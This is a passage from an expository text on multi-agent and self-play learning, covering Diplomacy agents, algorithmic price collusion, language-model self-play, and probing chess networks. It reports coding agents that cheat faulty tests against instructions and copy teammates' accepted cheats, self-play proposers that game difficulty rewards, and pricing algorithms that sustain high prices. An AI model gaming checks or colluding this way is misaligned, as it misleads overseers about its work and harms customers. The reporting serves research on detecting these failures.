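The same team's next agent, Diplodocus, kept its play close to people's throughout training. Its search assumes that players maximise

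reward - λ × D(π, τ)

where τ is a policy trained to imitate human players and D measures how far the policy π departs from it. With a large λ a player imitates people, and with a small one it mostly pursues reward. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of both types but chooses its own moves with a small λ. In a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six people, the four programs played 50 games apiece.

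| Program | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | self-play held closer to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | self-play held more loosely to human play | 26% |
| BRBot | trained to beat an imitation of human players | 23% |
| DORA | self-play without human games | 13% |

The standard errors of 3 to 4 points are too large to rank Diplodocus against BRBot or the best people, but both versions of Diplodocus clearly did better than DORA. Starting from human play was not enough to match Diplodocus. In a separate test against a varied set of programs, an agent that began with human-trained networks and then learned freely scored 15 per cent, compared with 13 for DORA and 28 to 29 for the two versions of Diplodocus.

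In Go, agreement with human moves was a poor measure of strength. In Diplomacy, the agents that were not trained to stay close to human play diverged from it and scored much worse against human-like opponents. Human examples are more valuable when the other players have to understand what an agent is doing.

### Scarce apples

Agents that learn side by side may also come into conflict. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained two agents whose learning affected each other, though the agents had separate networks, so this was not strictly self-play. In their game Gathering, an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. It can also fire a beam at its rival. Hits bring no reward, but two of them remove the rival from the game for a while.

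When apples grew back slowly, the agents learned to fire at each other often, because an agent that removed its rival had all the apples to itself. When apples were plentiful, they fired much less. The reward function was the same in both cases, so someone who checked only that could not have predicted whether the agents would be peaceful or aggressive.

Larger networks made the agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack, a hunting game that rewards wolves more if both are near the prey when it is caught. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger network helps with whichever behaviour is harder to learn, which is aiming at a moving rival in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. Whether greater ability makes agents more or less cooperative therefore depends on the game.

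### Pricing algorithms that keep prices high

In a market, cooperation between sellers can harm everyone else. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulates two firms whose prices are set by algorithms. In each period, both algorithms choose one of 15 prices at the same time, based only on the two prices from the period before. They have no instructions to cooperate and can't communicate.

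Each firm uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate Q of the long-run profit from each price in each situation. With 225 possible pairs of previous prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates one of them:

new Q = (1-α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best Q in the next situation)

In the main experiment, α was 0.15 and δ, the weight on future profit, was 0.95. The algorithms at first chose prices at random, then gradually came to choose the one with the highest Q. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions, normally stopping each when neither firm's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods. They measured the result as

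Δ = (average profit - competitive profit) / (monopoly profit - competitive profit)

so 0 means full competition and 1 means that the firms earn as much as a monopolist would. The average was 0.85. In this model a unit costs 1 to make, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each firm earns about 0.22 per period under competition and 0.34 under monopoly, so a Δ of 0.85 corresponds to about 0.32. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price would also cut the share of customers who buy anything from 94 to 73 per cent. Neither algorithm's objective includes that loss. With three firms Δ was 0.64, and with four it was 0.56.

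To find out why neither firm undercut the other, the researchers forced one algorithm to lower its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the rival typically cut its own price to about 1.54, and prices usually climbed back within five to seven periods. Cutting its price lowered the firm's long-run profit in more than 95 per cent of cases. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as punishment followed by a return to cooperation. In support, they found that Δ fell to 0.16 when the algorithms gave much less weight to future profits (δ = 0.35), which should make the threat of later punishment less effective.

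### Punishment, or a habit of the pair?

A re-examination published in October 2026, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, casts doubt on this explanation. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and again found high prices, about two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level. They also reproduced the fall and recovery after a price cut. But when they forced one firm to raise its price, the rival cut its own price in 960 of the pairs. In 914 pairs, every possible combination of prices eventually led back to the same prices, so prices would recover after any disturbance.

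A punishment should also make undercutting unprofitable. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, but the best plan against the partner's fixed strategy raised profit by an average of 17.5 per cent. The algorithms had stopped experimenting before they found such plans. In five pairs trained until their strategies were stable, as in the original study, the gain was still 10.4 per cent.

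The evidence is therefore strong for the high prices but not for the punishment. This may not hold for other kinds of algorithm, since *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* (2023) reports a recognisable pattern of reward and punishment among agents that use neural networks.

### How realistic are the simulations?

An obvious objection is that training takes too long. With one typical group of settings, the algorithms needed an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years at five minutes per period. Prices began to rise much earlier, though, and a firm could train its algorithm in a simulation first. However, when Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, Δ fell from 0.85 to about 0.2, so what an algorithm learns with one partner is of little immediate use with another.

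The market is also simple, and both firms use the same kind of algorithm. When a firm entered and left the market at random, Δ fell below 0.6. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) finds no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Firms do use learning algorithms of some kind, though. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a finding that 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software describe their algorithms as self-learning. The kind of algorithm matters, because those that also estimate what untried prices would have earned set competitive prices, according to research summarised in *Learning to Charge More* (2025).

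Language models weaken the objection about training time. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that these models can work from ordinary instructions in many markets without lengthy trial and error. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models divided up markets without communicating directly. But *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and data.

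Reading the agents' reasoning may not reveal collusive pricing. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine language models in markets with two and three firms. The model whose stated reasoning most faithfully reflected the structure of its decisions still priced above the competitive level in both types of market.

### Checking agents one at a time

A pricing algorithm that earns high profits is doing what its owner asked, and an inspector would find no instruction to collude. Testing it without its training partner could also miss the harm, because high prices can depend on which algorithms are paired. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched each of their trained algorithms with nine scripted opponents, prices were on average only 16 per cent of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level, compared with 67 per cent when the same algorithms played their training partners.

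Hanabi agents play very well with the partners they trained with but fail with unfamiliar ones. Tests that use only the training partners miss this failure, so an overseer needs to test agents both in the combinations people will use and with unfamiliar partners.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, which correspond closely to Hanabi, Gathering and the pricing experiments. It also lists seven factors that can increase risk: unequal information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, agency that emerges at the group level, and multi-agent security weaknesses. Most of these concern relations between agents, so someone inspecting a single agent can easily miss them.

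The law has a similar gap. *Learning to Charge More* notes that firms that coordinate prices without communicating are generally acting lawfully. A regulator who looks for punishment may also miss high prices that persist without it. Measuring prices directly avoids this problem. Breaking up established pairs of algorithms could also help, but perhaps not for long. When Calvano and colleagues let their re-paired algorithms continue learning, profits rose again, though to a somewhat lower level than before, and the algorithms settled in less than a tenth of the original training time.

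## Self-play and agent populations in language models

Board games and markets produce a score by themselves, but when a language model practises mathematics or programming, its designers must supply a source of tasks and a way to mark the answers. In most current methods, one role proposes tasks, another solves them, and a program such as a code interpreter or a proof checker decides whether each answer is right. One model often plays both roles. As the solver improves, the proposer has to find harder tasks, which creates an autocurriculum like the one in hide-and-seek. Unlike in Go, where the rules fix what counts as a game, the proposer can invent tasks that earn it reward but teach the solver nothing.

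### Absolute Zero

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models on short Python programs that the models wrote themselves. Each task involves a program, an input and the resulting output. One of the three is missing, and the model has to work it out.

| Task | The solver sees | The solver supplies | How Python checks the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | program and input | output | compares it with the real output |
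| Abduction | program and output | a possible input | runs the program on that input |
| Induction | some inputs and outputs, with a short description | program | runs it on further inputs |

Before accepting a new program, the system runs it twice to check that it gives the same result each time. Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged.

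The proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeds in eight attempts at each task. If every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds, the reward is 0. Otherwise it is 1 - s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. One success gives the highest reward, 0.875, while two give 0.75 and seven give 0.125.

The proposer can't control the exact number of successes, though. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, its average reward is

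(1-p) - (1-p)^8

The proposer's average reward is largest, at about 0.65, when p is about 0.26, so the proposer does best with tasks that the solver gets right roughly two times in eight. If p is only 0.05, the average reward falls to 0.29, because the solver usually fails all eight attempts. The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, -0.5 for a wrong answer and -1 for an answer in the wrong format.

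### What the gains show

Zhao and colleagues tested the models before and after self-play on mathematics and coding problems that were not used in training. The scores are percentages.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Coding | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 18.8 → 26.5 | 51.2 → 54.9 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 23.9 → 39.1 | 56.6 → 61.6 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
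| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 20.2 → 43.0 | 60.0 → 63.6 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.4 → 6.8 | 28.5 → 31.6 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

The 7-billion-parameter model beat the best comparable earlier model by 1.8 points, even though the earlier model had trained on 57,000 problems collected by people. The margin is small, since one more correct answer in either of the two 30-question AIME contests would raise the average by almost 0.3 points.

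The "zero data" in the paper's subtitle refers only to this stage of training. The starting models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and the results depended heavily on what they had learned. The 7-billion-weight coding model began with lower mathematics scores than its general-purpose counterpart and finished with slightly higher ones. Llama gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 when another method trained the same model on human mathematics problems. The scores show that a model can keep improving after its initial training without people writing tasks for it, but not whether self-play taught the models new methods or made them use familiar ones more reliably.

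Training the proposer contributed less than training the solver. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and prompted the model for new tasks, the general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4. Training both roles raised it to 46.8.

### Unrequested habits and a worrying passage

The models developed several habits that they were not explicitly rewarded for. When writing programs, they often put step-by-step plans in the comments. When looking for an input that would produce a given output, they tried one candidate after another until the output matched, and their answers to these tasks grew longest during training. One model switched to Chinese partway through an English explanation.

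It is doubtful that these habits are emergent under the definition used so far, because the starting models had learned from human code, which is full of explanatory comments. Self-play may only have made the habits more frequent. The proposed programs also became more complex and varied without any reward for either quality, but the prompts had asked for difficult and creative programs.

Zhao and colleagues also flagged an "uh-oh moment". While planning a task, the Llama model wrote that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They took this as a sign that such training still needs oversight. But the model had been prompted to write a program whose output would be hard to deduce, and the prompt called the exercise an IQ test and mentioned a "test subject". In its previous sentence, the model had proposed a "ludicrous and convoluted"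 function that would keep other models guessing. The passage reads like an exaggerated restatement of the assignment and is weak evidence of any aim beyond it. Giving the same prompts to Llama before self-play training would help show whether the training affected the wording.

### Learning to reason from simple games

A language model can also play ordinary zero-sum games in text. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, three-card Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One model played both sides, wrote out its reasoning before each move, and received a reward of +1, 0 or -1 at the end of each game.

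The two sides of a game can have unequal chances, so Liu and colleagues kept a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtracted it from the reward. If the player who moves first averages +0.2, its win counts as 0.8 and its loss as -1.2, while a win for the other player counts as 1.2. Without this correction, the model's score on reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent, and its explanations shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, which would leave an overseer almost no reasoning to read.

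With the correction, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent. Training on poker alone raised it to 43.4. A model trained to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model reached only 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, also improved reasoning less than self-play did, even though the model's win rate against Gemini rose from 0 to 62.5 per cent. In self-play, the win rate against a slightly older copy stayed close to 50 per cent.

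Liu and colleagues think the games taught habits that are useful in mathematics, such as working through a problem case by case. Late in training, this habit appeared in 72 per cent of the games examined and 71 per cent of the mathematics solutions, according to a model used as a classifier. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions.

Game training may have raised the reasoning scores partly by teaching the model to answer in a usable form. Before training, the model won 17.5 per cent of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5 per cent. In a dice game that none of the training included, it won 0.2 per cent, but a model trained to follow instructions won 97.6 per cent without any practice at games. The starting model was probably losing because its answers were not in a usable form. Consistent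 with this, an instruction-trained Llama model gained only 2.0 points, and a model already trained on reasoning problems gained 1.4.

### Tasks that earn reward and teach nothing

In one less successful experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the proposer to build new programs out of earlier ones, hoping that each addition would make the task harder. The proposer often wrote a program f that just returned the result of the earlier program g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). This met the requirement without making the task harder.

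Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, argue that such failures are why self-play in language models usually stops producing improvements. Over a long run, a proposer that earns reward only for difficulty learns to make tasks artificially complicated. The researchers tested this on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Their model had 7 billion weights and was already trained to write such proofs.

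Their remedy adds a third role, the Guide. For each theorem that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler one. The solver makes eight attempts at it, and the Guide, a frozen copy of the starting model, rates how relevant and how cleanly stated it is. The proposer's reward is

(1 - s) × Guide's score

A task receives no reward if every attempt fails or if it is among the easiest 30 per cent of the batch. On a scale from 0 to 1, a task with two successes in eight attempts and a Guide's score of 0.4 would receive a reward of 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3.

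When Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide, more than 80 per cent of the invented theorems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10 per cent of the original theorems. The conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver proved more of these invented theorems than before but fewer of the real ones. Someone who measured progress by the number of invented theorems proved would have thought that removing the Guide had helped.

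The Guide had a smaller effect on the final result. Extrapolating from the training curves, Bailey and colleagues estimate that the method would eventually prove 67.1 per cent of the theorems with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it, though these estimates vary by about 1.1 points. The advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning is clearer, with an estimated ceiling 7 per cent higher. Self-play with the Guide proved almost 10 per cent of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary training never proved.

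After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had also proved more of the theorems than a version with 671 billion weights. This doesn't make it the better prover in general, because it had trained on these same theorems and used nearly 1,900 attempts per theorem, including attempts at invented ones, while the larger model had four.

The solver can also cause a plateau. Under a different training rule, its attempts at a task became almost identical, so it tended to succeed either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning. Freezing the proposer caused another kind of plateau, because the solver soon mastered every task the proposer could generate.

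People still did some of the supervision. During a long trial run, Bailey and colleagues checked the invented theorems for flaws and rewrote the Guide's instructions to penalise the flaws they found. The Guide rates only the quality of tasks, while Lean checks whether a proof is correct.

Software has no equally strict check. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a proposer could write a programming task along with the tests for checking solutions. They also cite a self-play method for code repair, which bases its invented problems on real data. But passing tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, and a faulty test can reward a wrong answer.

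### Starting from random weights

The models described so far had all learned from human text before self-play began. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, removed this advantage by starting two networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights. The generator writes programs in a tiny programming language, a simulated computer runs them, and the learner tries to predict the output one byte at a time. Bytes are numbers from 0 to 255, and sequences of them can encode text, sound or images.

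Rewarding the generator for difficulty fails here in the simplest possible way, because random bytes are as hard to predict as anything can be and contain nothing to learn. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a sequence for extending what the learner has recently been learning. Leaving out a scaling factor for each weight, the reward is

|g · d|

where g lists how much the learner's error on the sequence would change with each weight, and d lists how far each weight has moved over the second half of training so far. Suppose that the learner has two weights and d is (0.3, 0). A sequence with g = (2, 0) earns 0.6, while one with g = (0, 5) earns nothing. Sequences that the learner already predicts well have a g close to zero. Random ones should have a g unrelated to d, so both should earn little.

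The generator soon found programs that produce recognisable mathematical sequences. The Fibonacci numbers appeared by round 512, whereas random sampling would have needed more than 53,000 rounds on average. The learner also became better at predicting real text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. Its error on web text followed

error = E + A × C^(-0.123)

where C is the amount of computation and E and A are constants. Ten times as much computation therefore removes about a quarter of the error above the floor E. The floor remains because no amount of practice on invented programs can teach a network facts about the world. After seeing several examples, the learner could also reverse a string of characters almost perfectly.

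These results are better evidence than Absolute Zero's that self-play can create general skills instead of drawing out what a model has learned from people. But the skills are far more basic. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and training on artificial grammars worked better than self-play for text and code. Cowsik and colleagues also used errors on real text and DNA to choose the training settings, so human data had a small indirect role.

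### When the judge is a model

No program can check whether a story is good or a research idea is promising, so self-play on such tasks needs another model as the judge. In *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested how easily such judges are misled. They collected 150 comparisons between answers in which length, formatting or tone could distract from quality. Nine models chose the better answer in 36 to 54 per cent of cases, about as often as guessing would. When given explicit marking criteria, they chose it in 64 to 84 per cent.

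Yu and colleagues deliberately chose misleading comparisons, so these figures overstate how often a judge would err on ordinary answers. But training makes misleading answers more common. If a judge prefers long answers, a solver rewarded by that judge will learn to write long answers, whether or not they are better. If the judge is also trained in the same loop, both can drift without any outside check to reveal it.

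A similar problem can cause a plateau. Yu and colleagues describe two models that trained on answers they had labelled themselves. By the third round, the smaller model's score on mathematics tests had risen from 37.1 to 40.3, and the larger model's from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds improved the models little or made them worse, probably because labelling errors had accumulated.

Proposers can also run out of variety. Yu and colleagues asked several models for 1,000 tasks each and estimated how many distinct kinds the results contained. Without examples, the two most varied models produced the equivalent of 11 or 12 kinds. Prompts that drew on a whole set of human-written tasks raised the figure to 29. Yu and colleagues propose retiring tasks that the solver has mastered and looking for new ones that fill gaps, but their position paper doesn't test a complete system.

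### Cheating that spreads between trained agents

Language models also influence one another after training, when agents work in teams and read each other's code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines how cheating spreads this way. The study involved no self-play training, and the models' weights stayed fixed, so an agent's behaviour could change only because of what it read.

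Vaid ran 17 experiments and committed to the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments used 20,111 agents in total, with an agent counted again in each new round. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so a correct program would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the expected wrong answer for that one input.

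Most of the experiments used an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. These are some of its results from several experiments.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| the problem alone | 7% |
| the problem and a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| teammates' honest work only | 4% |
| a teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| a teammate's cheat, after a reviewing model had rejected nearly all such cheats | 34% |

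The contrast between 94 and 4 per cent may exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat, because a problem that leads one agent to cheat is likely to lead its teammates to cheat too. Vaid avoided this difficulty in other experiments by planting the cheats. One planted cheat, marked as accepted, raised the cheating rate from 44 to 96 per cent.

Other models reacted differently to the same change. Cheating rose from 9 to 86 per cent in gpt-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent in gpt-5.6-terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This result may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks, since Vaid cites an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

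Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copied the cheat, and the evidence supports both. The label "accepted" may act as permission. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent with the addition of one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. But 68 per cent is still high, which suggests that agents also copied the cheat because it showed them a way to pass a test that no honest program could pass.

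The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again when they could not see any teammate's work, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depended on the text of the earlier conversation.

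To study larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were honest, and no work was labelled. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread also depends on the task.

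Warnings were much less effective once a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent copied one marked as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends accepting work only after it has passed hidden tests. As with the pricing algorithms, the behaviour depended on the other agents, and testing gpt-5.6-luna alone would have shown a cheating rate of only 7 per cent.

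Self-play training could make the effects of a faulty test last longer. In Vaid's experiments, a faulty test produced a misleading label that affected agents only while they could read it. If a training system used that test to assign rewards, it would change the model's weights to make cheating more likely. Vaid leaves open whether cheats that the test accepted would have a lasting effect if they entered a training set.

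## Reading learned strategies from inside the network

A strategy that a network learned in training may not show in its play until the right situation comes up. Researchers have therefore tried to read learned strategies from the network's activity, the numbers its units produce while it processes a position. Self-play programs suit this work well. AlphaZero, for example, was trained without human games, so any human concept found in its network can't have come from imitation.

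### How a probe works

A probe is a small model trained to read one chosen quantity from a network's activity. McGrath and colleagues used probes to look for human chess concepts in AlphaZero, as follows:

1. Choose a concept and write a program that computes it from the board. It can be a yes-or-no matter, such as whether a player can take the enemy queen, or a score, such as how freely the pieces can move. Many of the concepts came from the scoring function of the chess engine Stockfish 8.
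2. Label positions with it. The positions came from human games, with up to 100,000 for fitting each probe and others set aside for testing.
3. Run the positions through AlphaZero's network and record the activity z at one of its 20 layers. Each layer produces 16,384 numbers.
4. Find weights w and a constant b that bring w·z + b close to the label c.
5. Test the probe on the positions set aside, and compare it with a probe fitted to the raw board.

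For a score, step 4 minimises

average of (w·z + b - c)² + λ × (sum of the absolute weights + |b|)

The second term penalises every non-zero weight, so the probe uses only a small part of the activity. A model this simple can't compute much about chess on its own, so if it predicts accurately, the network has probably already computed most of the information it needs.

The measure of success is r², which is 1 minus the ratio of the probe's total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. Suppose four positions have true scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the probe predicts 0.5, 1, 2 and 2.5. Its squared errors add up to 0.5. Always guessing the average, 1.5, would give 5, so r² is 1 − 0.5/5 = 0.9.

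The comparison with the raw board is essential because the board already determines all of these concepts. A network can only rearrange that information into a form that a simple model can read. A probe can count pieces directly from the board, so finding the count in a deep layer proves little. If a probe fails on the board but succeeds on layer ten, the first ten layers have computed something useful.

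Even then, the network may not use the concept. The probe may have detected a different quantity that usually accompanies the concept, or a by-product that has no effect on the move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their method finds correlations, not causes. To show that a network uses a concept, researchers have to change the network's activity and check whether its output changes too.

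### Human concepts without human games

Many concepts were much easier to read from AlphaZero's trained network than from the board. For Stockfish's overall score, r² was very low early in training but passed 0.75 in the deeper layers by step 64,000. Probes for whether the opponent threatened checkmate improved from layer to layer, which suggests that the network computes some of the opponent's possible replies before any search begins.

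To find out which concepts went with AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues reversed the calculation and predicted its forecast, v, from the concepts. Material, the value of the pieces, mattered first, and king safety and mobility mattered only later. When the researchers used piece counts alone, the fitted piece values approached those in chess textbooks by about training step 128,000.

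Many concepts became easier to read from AlphaZero's network at around step 32,000, just as its play was changing quickly. It adopted the standard first move e4 within about 10,000 steps, or one per cent of its training. The timing suggests that the new concepts and the new openings are connected, but it doesn't show which led to which.

As a separate check, the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik studied random samples of games between versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He judged that the version from training step 32,000 beat the one from step 16,000 because it evaluated material better, and that the main improvement by step 64,000 was in king safety. His account matches the order found in the analysis of v.

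The reconstructions were incomplete, however, and a low r² can have several causes. The network may not compute the concept, it may spread the information over too many units for a sparse probe to collect, or it may evaluate positions differently from Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's overall score made its largest errors. In all 12 of those where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring function can ignore such a capture because its search will find it, whereas AlphaZero's network seems to take the capture into account already.

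The layer researchers probe also affects what they find. Probes for threats and for the balance of pieces worked best in early layers and much less well in later ones, so researchers who examined only the last layer would have underestimated what the network had computed.

### The readouts in OpenAI Five

Berner and colleagues built similar readouts into OpenAI Five by attaching small networks to the output of its memory layer. They trained these networks to predict whether the team would win and which enemy buildings each hero would soon help destroy. Training the building readout did not change the rest of the network, so the readout could use only information that was already there.

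A building score is lower when the expected attack is further away. The discount has a horizon of two minutes, so if a building has a probability P of falling after t minutes, its score should be roughly

P × e^(-t/2)

A tower that is certain to fall in two minutes therefore scores about 0.37, and so does a tower with a 37 per cent chance of falling immediately. This means the scores are not calibrated probabilities. The tower could eventually fall after far more than 37 per cent of the moments that score 0.37.

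For one of the games against OG, the researchers charted all five heroes' scores for each of OG's buildings. From a chart like this, a spectator can see a likely target before the heroes reach it, and whether they are all heading for the same one. But an accurate forecast doesn't necessarily show that the system has a plan. If the defenders have just died, anyone who knows the game can predict that a nearby tower will fall. To show that the system had chosen the tower as a target, researchers would need to alter the relevant part of its memory and see whether the heroes went elsewhere.

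### Look-ahead in a chess network

Researchers have done this kind of experiment on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's method. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the engine's search and studied the network alone, which still plays at a rating above 2,600 on the website Lichess. They wanted to know whether the network looks ahead to future moves or only recognises patterns in the current position.

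The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that Leela's network solved and a weaker network did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran the original puzzle through Leela, replacing the activity for one square at one layer with the activity from the changed board. If this made the correct move much less likely, the original activity had contained information the network used to choose that move.

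One important square was where the player would move a piece after the opponent's reply. Replacing its activity at layer 10 typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the correct move's probability from 50 to 13 per cent. Apart from this square, the changed square and the landing square of the first move, even the most influential square in each puzzle had a much smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

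The researchers also found a route by which this information reaches the immediate decision. The network uses about 1.5 million numbers, called attention weights, to set how much each square draws on the others. One of them links the landing square of the later move to that of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting this number to zero reduced the correct move's chances by at least as much as the equivalent of a fall from 50 to 18 per cent. A probe correctly predicted the later move in 92 per cent of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 per cent when used on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

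This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone could give, but it comes from puzzles chosen because they probably require look-ahead. Leela may handle most ordinary positions with simpler rules. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, though how far ahead it looks depends heavily on the position.

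Haoxing Du did a similar study of the Go program Leela Zero in 2023 and traced its judgement of ladders to a very small set of components. The study doesn't settle whether such a network learns the general rule or memorises particular ladders, a question Tian and colleagues raised about their own program.

### Finding the right move and not playing it

The network may look ahead without acting on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same version of Leela with a method that shows which move the network would choose if its calculation stopped at a given layer. In thousands of puzzles, the network would have chosen the winning move at an intermediate layer, but its final output was a different move. Nearly half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

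Sandmann and colleagues repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles and found that the network was still looking ahead. Probes correctly predicted the later move in up to 79 per cent of these puzzles, compared with 90 per cent of solved puzzles. The winning moves were mostly sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. Its later layers also gave more weight to king safety and to limiting the opponent's threats.

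To test whether this caution was responsible, the researchers shifted the network's activity at a late layer so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, while shifts in random directions had much less effect. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the modified network gained 519 correct solutions and lost 129. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved. This makes the result harder to interpret, because chess puzzles reward aggression, and a less cautious network would do better at them even if caution were only part of what had gone wrong.

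When Sandmann and colleagues applied the search that supplies the network's training targets to the forgotten puzzles, the search gave the winning move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average, so the training objective was not at fault. Such positions probably never came up in training. The network seems to have learned a preference for safety that works in ordinary games and then applied it to positions where it fails.

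An overseer who finds look-ahead in the network may therefore expect it to play a checkmate that it will miss. If the overseer sees only the wrong move, they may conclude that the network can't find the right one, even though a small change to its activity, or more search, would lead it to that move.

### Concepts that people have not named

All of these probes test for something that a person chose in advance. McGrath and colleagues also tried a method that needs no labels. It breaks a layer's activity into 36 recurring patterns, whose weighted sum approximates the original activity. People still had to work out what the patterns meant. Some were easy to recognise, such as the squares that a player's pieces can reach along diagonals, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained.

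Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. They chose positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. In each one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with worse lines that it had considered. They then looked for the vector v with the smallest total of absolute weights that satisfied

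v · z(chosen line) ≥ v · z(worse line)

at every step, where z is again the network's activity. If the activity is (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 4) in the worse one, v = (1, 0) meets the condition because 3 is more than 1, while v = (0, 1) does not. The vector represents something that the better line has more of. The researchers also searched for concepts that the better line avoids, by reversing the inequality.

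Most such vectors are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. To test whether a concept could be taught, they first trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the same moves as the final version, on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. This removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. They then kept a concept only if patterns of activity from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

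In the last test, four of the world's top grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions. All four improved. In one of the positions, most players would capture a pawn on the side of the board where the fighting is. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to begin moving its pieces to the other side.

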